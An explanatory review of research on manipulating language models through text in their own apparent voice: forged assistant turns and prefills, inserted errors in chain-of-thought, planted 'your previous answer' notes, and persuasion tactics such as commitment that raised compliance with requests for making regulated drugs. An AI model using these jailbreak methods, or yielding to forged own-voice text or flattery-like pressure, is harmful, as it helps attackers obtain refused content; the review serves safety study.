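# How Language Models Are Manipulated With Their Own Words and Reasoning

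## What does it mean to use a model's own words against it?

A large language model predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots write their replies this way, so everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes afterwards.

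That loop gives people a way to manipulate models. Anyone who can get a model to write a certain sentence, or insert one where the model's own would appear, has some influence over the next sentence. Researchers have used such text to get models to make mistakes, change their opinions, and help with requests they would otherwise refuse. Own-voice text is a convenient name for any text in a model's context (the whole sequence of text it processes) that is, or looks like, the model's own earlier output or reasoning.

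### One stream of tokens

Developers usually build a chatbot by first training a "base" model on a huge body of text, so that it can continue almost any document, and then fine-tuning it on text laid out as conversations. The fine-tuned model works the same way, by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, explains that a chat is still just a sequence of tokens.

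A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a template joins the list into one string. The template also adds role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user, a tool such as a web search, or the model itself, whose role is usually called "assistant". Tags differ between models, even between two descendants of the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. The string usually ends with a tag that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

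*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what developers intend each tag to convey. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never obey. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue.

Tags also determine whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks system messages above those of developers (the customers who build products on the model), and developers' messages above users'. It gives assistant messages no authority, and says the model should not let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. An earlier reply therefore can't give the model orders, but it still records what the conversation has established,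 and a model that trusts and continues from that record will tend to stay consistent with it.

A model keeps no separate record of who wrote each part of its input. If two inputs match token for token, the model computes the same probabilities from both, even if the model wrote the earlier replies in one and someone else typed them in the other. It can only infer who wrote a passage from the passage itself, its tags and the text around it, and Ye and colleagues find that it infers a good deal from style.

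### Who keeps the history

A language model does not retain messages between requests. *Keeping track of information*, a University of Cambridge teaching notebook, describes each call to a model as an independent event, with the programmer responsible for anything that has to carry over. The big commercial interfaces work this way by default, so each time the user writes a new message, the client (the app or script that sends requests to the model) resends the entire conversation, including the model's replies.

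The client can therefore send a conversation that never happened. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives the example of a knock-knock joke in which the assistant has already asked who is there, although no model wrote that line. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* defines the assistant role as text sampled from the model, but also notes that developers may send assistant messages that the model never generated.

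Most uses of this freedom are innocent, such as showing a model two or three sample answers in the desired format. People using an ordinary chat website can usually write only in the user's turn. Both companies also offer to store conversations on their own servers, and providers have begun to limit some edits. For example, Anthropic can reject or drop a model's reasoning when the messages before it have changed.

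### Reasoning, examples and refusals

Many current models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through the problem, before they answer. This text has its own role tags, which according to Ye and colleagues are supposed to mean that the reasoning is the model's and that the model should act on its conclusions. OpenAI hides the raw text from users and developers. Some systems also remove it from the history once the answer is complete, as the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, describes in *harmony utils*. In the next turn, the history then contains the model's conclusions but not the reasoning that led to them.

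In-context learning is when a model picks up patterns from the text in its context, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will probably supply the French. Models pick up patterns of behavior in a similar way. If every earlier reply in a conversation rhymes, the next one is likely to rhyme too.

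Developers also train models to refuse some requests. The *Model Spec* calls for a refusal or a safe, partial answer to requests in certain categories. This training adjusts the model's weights, which changes the probabilities of the tokens that make up a refusal. It does not add a separate mechanism for blocking requests, although a provider may add filters outside the model. The probabilities still depend on the context, so adding text to the context can change whether the model refuses.

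Researchers measure how often this happens with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what it was trained to refuse. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a primary metric of the field but notes that its definition varies between studies. For example, if an attack works one time in ten, a study that counts every attempt reports 10%. A study that makes ten independent attempts at each request, and counts the request as broken if any of them works, reports about 65% for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, come from comparing rates that measure different things. A rate is most informative when compared with another from the same experiment,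 with one thing changed.

### Genuine, inserted and imitated text

Text in a model's own voice comes in three kinds, and a question about video games can illustrate all three. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of low-stakes options, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings.

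Suppose a model reliably prefers indie games and answers accordingly. The user then asks for one final choice. The context now includes the first answer, which the model itself wrote earlier in the conversation.

Inserted text is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn. Wang and colleagues wrote arguments for blockbusters and put them in three places. The first was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. The second was the first 25 words or so of the current reply, cut off mid-sentence for the model to finish. The third was a piece of unfinished reasoning that the model had to continue. Wang and colleagues call all three prefills, but Anthropic's guide uses the word only for text at the very end of the conversation, which the model directly continues. In this narrower and more useful sense, a prefill is the opening of a model's reply or reasoning,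 written by someone else. A forged earlier reply doesn't qualify, because the model still writes the opening of its next turn itself.

A user can imitate the model's text in their own message, without altering the model's turn. The message contains a paragraph in the model's style, with a comparison of the two sorts of game, some self-doubt, and a conclusion in favor of blockbusters. The tags around it correctly mark it as the user's. The same paragraph could also appear in a document or web page that the model reads for the user, so imitation needs no special access to the interface.

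Text that appears where the model's own output would go is also either on-policy, if the model sampled it, or off-policy, if it came from another source. Inserted text is usually off-policy and may be detectable because it contains wording the model would seldom choose. But a developer can paste in a reply that the same model wrote in another conversation. That reply is on-policy even though it was inserted, so its wording gives little sign of the insertion.

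Four lines of research, usually pursued separately, deal with this material. The first covers commitment and sycophancy across turns, and mostly studies text the model actually wrote. Researchers test whether granting a small request makes a model more likely to grant a larger one, and when it drops a correct answer to please the user. The second fills the context with invented exchanges in which the assistant has already behaved as the attacker wants, and relies on in-context learning to make the model continue the pattern. The third studies prefilling, where someone else writes the first words of a reply and the model continues from there. The fourth supplies a forged chain of thought, either in the model's own reasoning or, as Ye and colleagues do, inside a user message or a tool's output.

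### Why models need their own words

Because of their architecture, language models would lose most of their usefulness if developers tried to solve the problem by training them to disregard what they have written.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, allows only a limited number of steps that each build on the last. To do more, the model has to write a token, which is fed back in at the bottom of the stack for the next pass to use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory because text is the only route by which results from a transformer's later layers get back to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this limit as the length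 of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

A model can depend heavily on its chain of thought when a task has to be done in order. One example is working out where each of five cards ends up after a long list of swaps, since every swap acts on the result of the one before. Mathematicians call the general version the word problem of a finite group. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on such problems reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain of thought, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Replacing the chain with filler or a restatement of the question does not help, because the model needs the chain's content.

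The same paper also proves that once the chain is finished, a shallow computation can read the answer from it, because all the sequential work is already in the text. So on a problem of this kind, whoever writes the chain seems to largely determine the answer, since the final pass is too shallow to redo the work. A model could check a forged chain only by writing out more reasoning of its own.

Practical tasks also rely on written reasoning, though they isolate it less cleanly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tracks how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought. That length has been doubling about half as fast as the length of software tasks models can complete with a chain of thought, which had a published doubling time of 182 days. The comparison is loose because the two trends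 come from different kinds of task. Redwood attributes most of the gain in capability since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out.

Conversation also depends on a model's earlier words, though less than one might expect. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models shortened versions of real chat logs. Deleting the whole history hurt quality badly, but replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary did not, and often worked better than keeping the full text. In these logs, 36.4% of the users' messages could stand alone, while others, such as a complaint that the second reference on a list does not work, make no sense without the reply they refer to. The earlier replies in the main experiment came from the logs, not the model being tested, so strictly speaking they were inserted text. When Huang and colleagues used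 each model's own replies, leaving them out often made little difference.

They also found that a model's old replies can harm its later ones, which they call context pollution. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for a different method. With its old code still in the context, the model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. It wrote the program correctly when the old code was removed.

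Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave five models tasks split across several messages, then replayed the users' messages with every earlier reply replaced by a brief acknowledgement. Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the acknowledgements to the length of the original replies produced nearly the same gain, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter context. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one deletion improved the result. That figure is inflated because each conversation had about six replies to try deleting, and all the conversations had gone badly to begin with. Most single deletions changed nothing. A model's own earlier text is therefore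 mostly harmless or useful but occasionally causes the failure, and no simple rule separates the cases.

### Authorship and robustness

Rationalization is reasoning that justifies a conclusion already favoured. If a prefill opens a reply by stating a preference for blockbuster games, and the model goes on to praise their budgets and polish, the praise is a rationalization because the verdict came before the reasons. The term describes only the text, not the model's motives. It is also narrower than unfaithfulness, which *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) defines as a chain of thought's failure to reflect the model's actual cognition. A reader can recognise a rationalization from the order of events in the context, but establishing unfaithfulness requires some knowledge of the underlying computation.

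Two questions apply to all four lines of research. The first is whether authorship matters. A false statement in the context may sway a model regardless of who appears to have made it, in which case "own words" only describes where the attacker put the statement. Alternatively, the assistant's tag or a familiar style may give the same words extra weight. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that keep the words fixed and change only their apparent source.

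The second is whether training can make models robust. A model that distrusted everything in its own turn could not follow the five cards, so training has to teach it to reject bad text while still using good text. Robustness also involves two abilities that Wang and colleagues measure separately. Detection is saying that a passage is not one's own, and resistance is declining to follow it. A model can do either without the other. It may disown a sentence when asked and still argue for it, or it may drop the argument without showing that it noticed a forgery.

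## Does a model treat its own words differently from anyone else's?

Researchers had some reason to suspect that apparent authorship matters even before anyone ran experiments with the words held fixed. In *How language model hallucinations can snowball* (2024), Muru Zhang and colleagues showed that once a model has made a false claim, the text it writes next tends to agree with that claim. This snowballing could occur because the model doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but fails to use it when a wrong one is already in the text. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui devised an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations.

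### The same error in two places

Tsui gave models questions that came with a wrong answer, the simplest being 1 + 1 with the answer 3. In some cases, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer. In others, the user's message contained only the question, and the model's own turn began with the wrong answer as a prefill. The error and the wording around it were the same in both cases, and only the position of the role tag differed.

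In that example, the model corrected the user's 3 at some length and suggested a calculator or counting blocks as a check. When the 3 was in its own turn, the model ended the reply without adding anything. The correction shows that the model could recognize the error, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it left its own 3 uncorrected.

Tsui calls this shortfall the self-correction blind spot, and measures it as follows:

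blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of questions the model ultimately answers correctly despite the error. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, and 30% of the time when the same error is in its own. The blind spot is then 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625, or 62.5%. Out of every eight errors the model can correct for a user, it leaves five uncorrected in its own turn. Zero means the tag makes no difference, 100% means the model never corrects in its own turn what it can correct in the user's, and a negative figure means it does better with errors in its own turn. If a model corrects none of the user's errors, the calculation would require dividing by zero, so the formula sets the blind spot to zero.

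The test questions come from three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school-level math problems with worked solutions, into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with solutions that a language model really got wrong, though not necessarily the model under test.

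Across 14 open models that answer without first writing a long chain of thought, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The few commercial models that allow this kind of prefill also had a blind spot, which was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui found an average of 62.8% on puzzles about logic and tracking shuffled objects, so the problem isn't limited to arithmetic. The shuffled-object puzzles are much like the example of the five swapped cards. On these, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered from 99.6% of the errors when they were the user's and 9.6% when they were in its own turn. It could have redone the swaps in either case by writing more, but it seldom did so when the error was in its own turn.

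The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the drop in accuracy is small. On the hardest problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right answer 38.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 8% when it was in the model's own turn, a drop of 30 percentage points and a blind spot of about 79%. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 42.7%, a larger drop of 57 points but a smaller blind spot of 57%. Both accuracies are therefore worth checking before concluding that one model is more gullible than another.

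### Errors the models really made

All the errors above are inserted text. Tsui also looked at errors that models had made themselves, taken from two existing collections of model answers. Tsui showed each of three small models its own mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes, depending on the model and the type of question.

The 64.5% figure measures the blind spot, while the figure of under 11% measures how often a model corrects its own genuine errors when they appear to be the user's. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the blind spot shrinks when the errors are genuine. Tsui reports only the correction rate for these errors because the collections contain only errors that the model left uncorrected when it first wrote them. Its accuracy in its own turn is zero by construction, so the formula would give a blind spot of 100% for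 any model that corrected even one error in the user's message.

Suppose a model made 100 errors and corrects seven of them when a user presents them. It probably already had the knowledge to catch those seven, although a second attempt can also succeed by luck. The model may not know enough to correct the other 93, or it may know enough and still fail to. The 4.3–10.8% range is therefore a lower bound on the share of a model's errors that it could have caught, and it is weak evidence of how much the tag matters.

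A low figure is also to be expected, because models make most of their mistakes on questions that are hard for them, whereas an experimenter can insert mistakes into questions they find easy. When Tsui left out the olympiad-style problems in one collection, recovery rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The samples are small as well. In one group of 76 errors, the estimate was 5.3%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

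Neither figure measures how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use, and Tsui states that the 64.5% depends on the controlled design. The 64.5% is still probably the better guide to manipulation, because an attacker can choose an error that the model would normally catch.

### What closes the gap

When Tsui added "Wait" after the inserted error and let the model continue, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average. For the imaginary model with 80% and 30% accuracy, the same reduction would shrink the blind spot from 62.5% to about 7% and raise accuracy in its own turn from 30% to about 75%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

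The error is still in the model's turn when this happens, under the same tag, so the tag doesn't stop a model from correcting itself. The model rarely begins a correction there, but it can usually finish one once it has the first word. "Wait" is itself inserted text, so the technique used to insert an error can also lead the model to question it.

Tsui attributes the missing first word to training data. People who write or rate sample answers prefer polished ones, so the samples seldom show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In five widely used sets of ordinary training conversations, the typical example has no correction word such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", and 95% of the examples have at most one. In two sets generated by reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, the typical example has 30 in one set and 170 in the other.

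To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain errors and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, and from 97.1% to 34.7% on the school-level problems. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with math, yet the gains appeared on math problems, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than new arithmetic. The experiment shows that such examples can reduce the blind spot, but it doesn't prove that their absence created it.

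Reasoning models fit the same explanation. They have a small blind spot or none, and a few do slightly better when the error is in their own turn. The Qwen3 models can run with or without a chain of thought, so the two modes can be compared on the same weights. After an inserted error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without a chain of thought and 84.3% with one. Adding "Wait" when it ran without a chain of thought raised its accuracy to 86.8%.

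This limits how far the 64.5% figure applies today, since most of the strongest current models reason before they answer. But these models may still be misled by their own words. One that reliably catches arithmetic errors may still accept an opinion, or a forged argument that contains no errors.

### A direction inside the model

The difference between the two placements also leaves a trace in the model's internal computation. As a transformer processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Tsui recorded these at the last token of the error in both placements, subtracted the user version from the model version, and averaged the result over many examples:

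d = average of (h_model − h_user)

Here h stands for the activations, and d is a direction in activation space. From the middle layers onward, directions computed from different datasets were more similar than chance would predict, so d doesn't just encode something about arithmetic. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. The work covers Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

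A difference in activations could be a by-product that doesn't affect the output. To test this, Tsui kept the text the same and subtracted multiples of d from the activations while the model processed an error in its own turn. This moves the model's internal state toward the one it has when the error is the user's. The models generally corrected more errors as the multiple rose from 1 to 3. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction, or by a random vector of the same size, mostly had no such effect.

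At a multiple of 5, the intervention began to overshoot, and Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. The model also sometimes wrote the tag that opens an assistant's turn before making the correction, as if its own earlier text had become a user's message that needed a reply. This supports the view that d is related to whose turn the text is in.

Still, d can't fully explain the corrections, because adding "Wait" barely moves the activations along it. The shift averages 0.09 in one model and 0.01 in the other, while Tsui steered them with shifts of 1 to 3 in the same units. Corrections seem to arise in at least two ways, through the model's representation of roles and through words that usually come before rechecking.

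The experiment also changes the error's position in the conversation, not just its tag. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to begin a reply, which naturally comments on the wrong answer. If the error is in the model's own turn, the reply may already look complete, so the model is most likely to end it there. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. An experiment could separate tag from position by placing the error in a finished earlier reply and having the user ask the model to look again.

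*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot, but the theory contradicts itself. The proof of when "Wait" should work ends with the opposite inequality to the one in the theorem.

### Telling a model that an opinion is its own

Researchers can vary apparent authorship without editing the model's turn. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, put everything in the prompt and changed only the authorship label on a planted opinion. They used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm to others, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer can't be fixing a mistake.

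Wang and Koch first recorded which answer each model preferred. They then asked again, adding a note that falsely presented a different answer as one the model itself, the user or another AI had given earlier. They counted a model as having adopted the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than the one it originally preferred.

GPT-4o adopted the answer in the note 91% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4o's own, 44% when it was labeled as the user's and 17% when it was labeled as another AI's. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same ordering, with 80%, 61% and 49%. Qwen-2.5, a small model, adopted every answer labeled as its own or the user's, and 61% of those labeled as another AI's.

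The effect was much smaller in five other models. The gap between "your answer" and "another AI's answer" was 27 points in Qwen-3.7-Max and only 5 in GPT-5.4, though it ran in the same direction in all five. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models. The grouping is rough, since it counts DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, as older and Phi-4, from late 2024, as newer. But the effect nearly disappears between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which come from the same company.

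In the version that attributes the answer to the model, the note starts with "Note that your previous answer was", so the effect might come from "Note that" rather than "your". Wang and Koch therefore tested the two parts separately on 20 dilemmas. Across four models combined, adding or removing "your" made a significant difference, but removing "Note that" alone did not. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised the rate of adopting the planted answer from 10.0% to 35.8%. GPT-4o needed both parts, adopting the answer 80.6% of the time with the full note but only 24.2% with "your" alone. The wording made little difference for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

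It may be reasonable for a model to go along with a note about what it used to think. The model has no record of earlier conversations to check the note against, and on a question with no right answer, repeating an earlier answer is a sensible default. But any user can write such a note, without access to the model's turn or skill at imitating its style.

Apparent authorship affects whether a model adopts a view, but it doesn't seem to affect whether the model keeps that view when given an opposing argument. After a model had adopted the planted answer, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for its original favorite and counted how often it still preferred the planted answer. Seven of the eight models did so between 26% and 47% of the time, and Qwen-2.5 did so 86% of the time. Among the models with enough cases to compare, the rate didn't detectably depend on whether the answer had first appeared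 as the model's own, the user's or another AI's.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models also rate their own recent actions more favorably than the same actions in a user's message. Kumaran and colleagues found that models resist changing answers they can see they gave.

### Essays, dissonance and self-perception

In every experiment that varies the source of an error or opinion, the model reads something that someone else has prepared. A psychologist might object that people become attached to a position by arguing for it themselves. In psychology's induced-compliance paradigm, participants write an essay that contradicts an opinion they have already given. According to *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, the usual prediction is that their opinion will then move toward the essay's position, especially if they feel they chose to write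 it.

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance attributes the shift in attitude to discomfort. In the original version, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarizes it, people feel bad when they notice that related thoughts conflict, which motivates them to remove the conflict. Dissonance grows with the proportion of conflicting thoughts to agreeing ones, with important thoughts counting for more. Someone who opposes a policy and has just written an essay supporting it can't undo the essay, but can reduce the conflict by opposing the policy less. If an employer ordered the essay, the order accounts for their having written it, so there is less conflict to remove.

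Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often infer their attitudes from what they have done, much as an onlooker would. A person who freely wrote in favor of the policy concludes that they must like it, without having to feel any discomfort. Bem's theory began as a rival to Festinger's, but *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that researchers came to use self-perception for people whose views are vague to begin with, and dissonance for people whose actions plainly contradict what they believe.

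Self-perception is the easier of the two to apply to a language model because it doesn't require feelings. The essay and the request for it are both in the context, so the model can draw the same conclusion from them as an onlooker would.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the method on GPT-4o. In their first study they had it write 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against, and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. The prompts said that GPT-4o was free to choose a side but that one side would be more useful to the researchers. It then answered four questions about Putin's leadership, economic record, vision and effect on Russia. The researchers introduced these as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

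The ratings still moved in the direction of the essays. Lehr and colleagues report that, compared with the control, the favorable essays raised GPT-4o's rating of Putin by a Cohen's d of 2.16, and the hostile essays lowered it by 1.80. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

A simple explanation is that praise in the context makes more praise likely, regardless of how it got there. Lehr and colleagues called this a context window effect and reasoned that it should not depend on whether the model had a choice. In their second study, with 900 essays, they therefore compared the free-choice wording with an order to write for or against Putin. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

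| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Giving the model a choice instead of an order increased the essay's effect on its ratings of Putin in both directions. Relative to the matching control groups, choice added 0.29 to the rise after a favorable essay and 0.27 to the fall after a hostile one. Comparing the choice and no-choice groups directly makes the effect of choice look much weaker for hostile essays (d = 0.25) than for favorable ones (d = 0.98), because the choice wording also raised ratings slightly regardless of the essay. The difference in ratings between favorable and hostile essays grew from d = 3.23 under orders to d = 4.18 with a choice.

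Lehr and colleagues tested whether better essays could explain the effect of choice, since GPT-4o might have written better ones when offered a choice and then found them more persuasive. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Controlling for these ratings didn't noticeably reduce the effect.

It may be misleading to compare these effects with those in studies of people, where Lehr and colleagues stress that effects of this size do not occur. Every participant here is another run of the same model, and repeated runs probably differ much less than people do. A small spread within a group makes d large even when the average moves modestly.

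When GPT-4o was following orders, the favorable and hostile groups were already 1.76 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.32 when it was given a choice. About three quarters of the difference therefore appears without any choice. Lehr and colleagues say this is unlike people, who typically change their attitudes little under orders, and they accept that a context effect may be a second cause.

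### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the dissonance interpretation holds only if GPT-4o distinguishes text it wrote from text the user supplied. They repeated the first study but had GPT-4o write the essay in only half of the cases. In the other half, the user's message contained the essay.

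Cummins and colleagues ran this experiment in the ordinary chat interface, through the programming interface, and with the whole exchange packed into a single message that labeled the essay as the model's or the user's. In all three versions, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a favorable essay and lower after a hostile one, even when it had written none of the essay. In those cases it had no behavior of its own to justify, so they concluded that the ratings reflect sensitivity to context in general.

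They also argued that a context effect and a humanlike self are not competing hypotheses, because any effect of choice also has to come through the context. Small, arbitrary changes in a prompt often alter a model's output substantially, and they saw no evidence that the choice wording was more than another such change.

The original team, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidate this evidence. They also denied having humanized the model, since they had written only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had said that the results don't indicate sentience. Part of the dispute is over the word "dissonance". The preprint's title used "cognitive consistency", which names a pattern of behavior, but the title of the journal version, *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), uses "cognitive dissonance", which is also the name of a theory about what causes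 that pattern.

Spillover from the context explains why ratings follow an essay whether the user supplied it or GPT-4o was told to write it. Dissonance and self-perception theories have trouble with both cases, because a supplied essay is not the model's act and an ordered one tells an onlooker little about what the writer thinks. However, both theories predict that an apparent choice will strengthen the effect, and simple spillover does not. Cummins and colleagues can attribute the stronger effect to wording, but that explanation would fit equally well if choice had weakened the effect. Their reruns don't settle the question, because they varied who wrote the essay and not whether the model had a choice.

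The reruns found an effect for both kinds of essay, but the effects may differ in size, so authorship could still matter somewhat. Cummins and colleagues go too far if they mean that models treat text alike whatever its apparent source. Tsui got very different results by moving an identical error from one turn to the other, and Wang and Koch did so with GPT-4o by changing a few words. Any cue to authorship can affect how a model treats text, including style, which Ye and colleagues found can override the tags.

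The choice effect could also arise, without a self or an accident of wording, because a language model learns from human writing to predict what a given author will write next. People who volunteer to defend a politician usually think better of that politician than people who do it under orders. If the author of an essay in the conversation apparently chose to defend a politician, a model that predicts well should therefore predict warmer opinions of that politician from the same author afterwards. The model is then in the position of Bem's onlooker, with the assistant as the author. It could make the same inference about a character in a story.

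This reading makes a prediction that the others don't. If the user supplies the essay and says they chose freely to write it, the model should raise its estimate of how highly the user rates Putin, but its own rating should move no further than it does after any other supplied essay. If its own rating also moved further, the word "choose" would be causing the extra shift, regardless of who made the choice.

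## Does a small yes lead to a bigger one?

If a model infers its attitudes partly from what it appears to have done, then granting a small request could make it more willing to grant a larger one. Salespeople and charity collectors have long relied on this tendency in people.

### Two ways to ask twice

Psychologists call asking for a small favor before a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique. In a classic 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned Californian householders with a few questions about the soap they used. Days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list household products. More than half agreed, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who received only the second call. In another experiment, people who had done a small favor were more willing to put a large, ugly sign on their lawn, even if the favor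 had been for a different cause. A common explanation, based on Bem's self-perception theory, is that people who have helped once conclude that they are helpful. In language models, the commitment effect is that a model is more likely to grant a request after granting a smaller, related one.

The door-in-the-face technique begins with a request that is too large. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two years as unpaid counselors to young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who heard only the request about the zoo. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, notes that a direct replication also found the effect, although across many studies it is small. The technique works best when the same person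 makes both requests without delay, and an outrageous first request can backfire. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may feel they owe something to a requester who has backed down, feel guilty about refusing, or find the second request modest by contrast.

The foot-in-the-door technique leaves a yes in the conversation, while the door-in-the-face technique leaves a no. People tend to grant more requests after either, but a system that simply continued its past behavior would grant more after a yes and fewer after a no.

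### Seven kinds of persuasion

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested commitment and six other principles of persuasion from Cialdini's work. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making regulated substances. They ran a pilot to find substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, then drew one from each of six pharmacological categories.

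The researchers tested each principle with a pair of prompts, one that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority pair, for example, the request came from a famous scientist in one version and a stranger in the other. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. Another model scored the replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The compliance rates include partial answers, which omit details needed to carry out the procedure.

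Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. All seven principles had some effect. Commitment had the largest, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Social proof (suggesting that others do the same thing) raised it from 57% to 76%, and unity (a claim of kinship or shared identity) from 23% to 45%. Liking and reciprocity each added about seven points. Without commitment, the average rise would have been about 12 points instead of 16.

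In Jordan's results by model, commitment raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% for GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku 4.5 gained only 15.9 points, and commitment ranked fifth of the seven principles for it, which Jordan takes as a sign that the best technique varies from model to model. However, each model contributed the same number of conversations, so the 47% average implies that Haiku already complied about 82% of the time when simply asked and could have gained only about 18 points.

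### What changed since the preliminary study

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary version by the same group, tested one older model, GPT-4o mini, with requests for an insult and for instructions for making a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment raised it from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. When the researchers added more insults and drugs, the average effect of persuasion shrank to 28 percentage points, but commitment remained the most reliable principle. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%, even after they excluded cases where compliance was already 100% or stayed at 0%.

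The 2026 study used newer models from three companies, dropped the insults, chose its substances systematically and allowed for partial answers. The average effect of persuasion fell from about 39 points in the preliminary study to 16. Meincke and colleagues say this is partly because the insult was an easier request, but the preliminary figures don't support that explanation, since persuasion added 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug.

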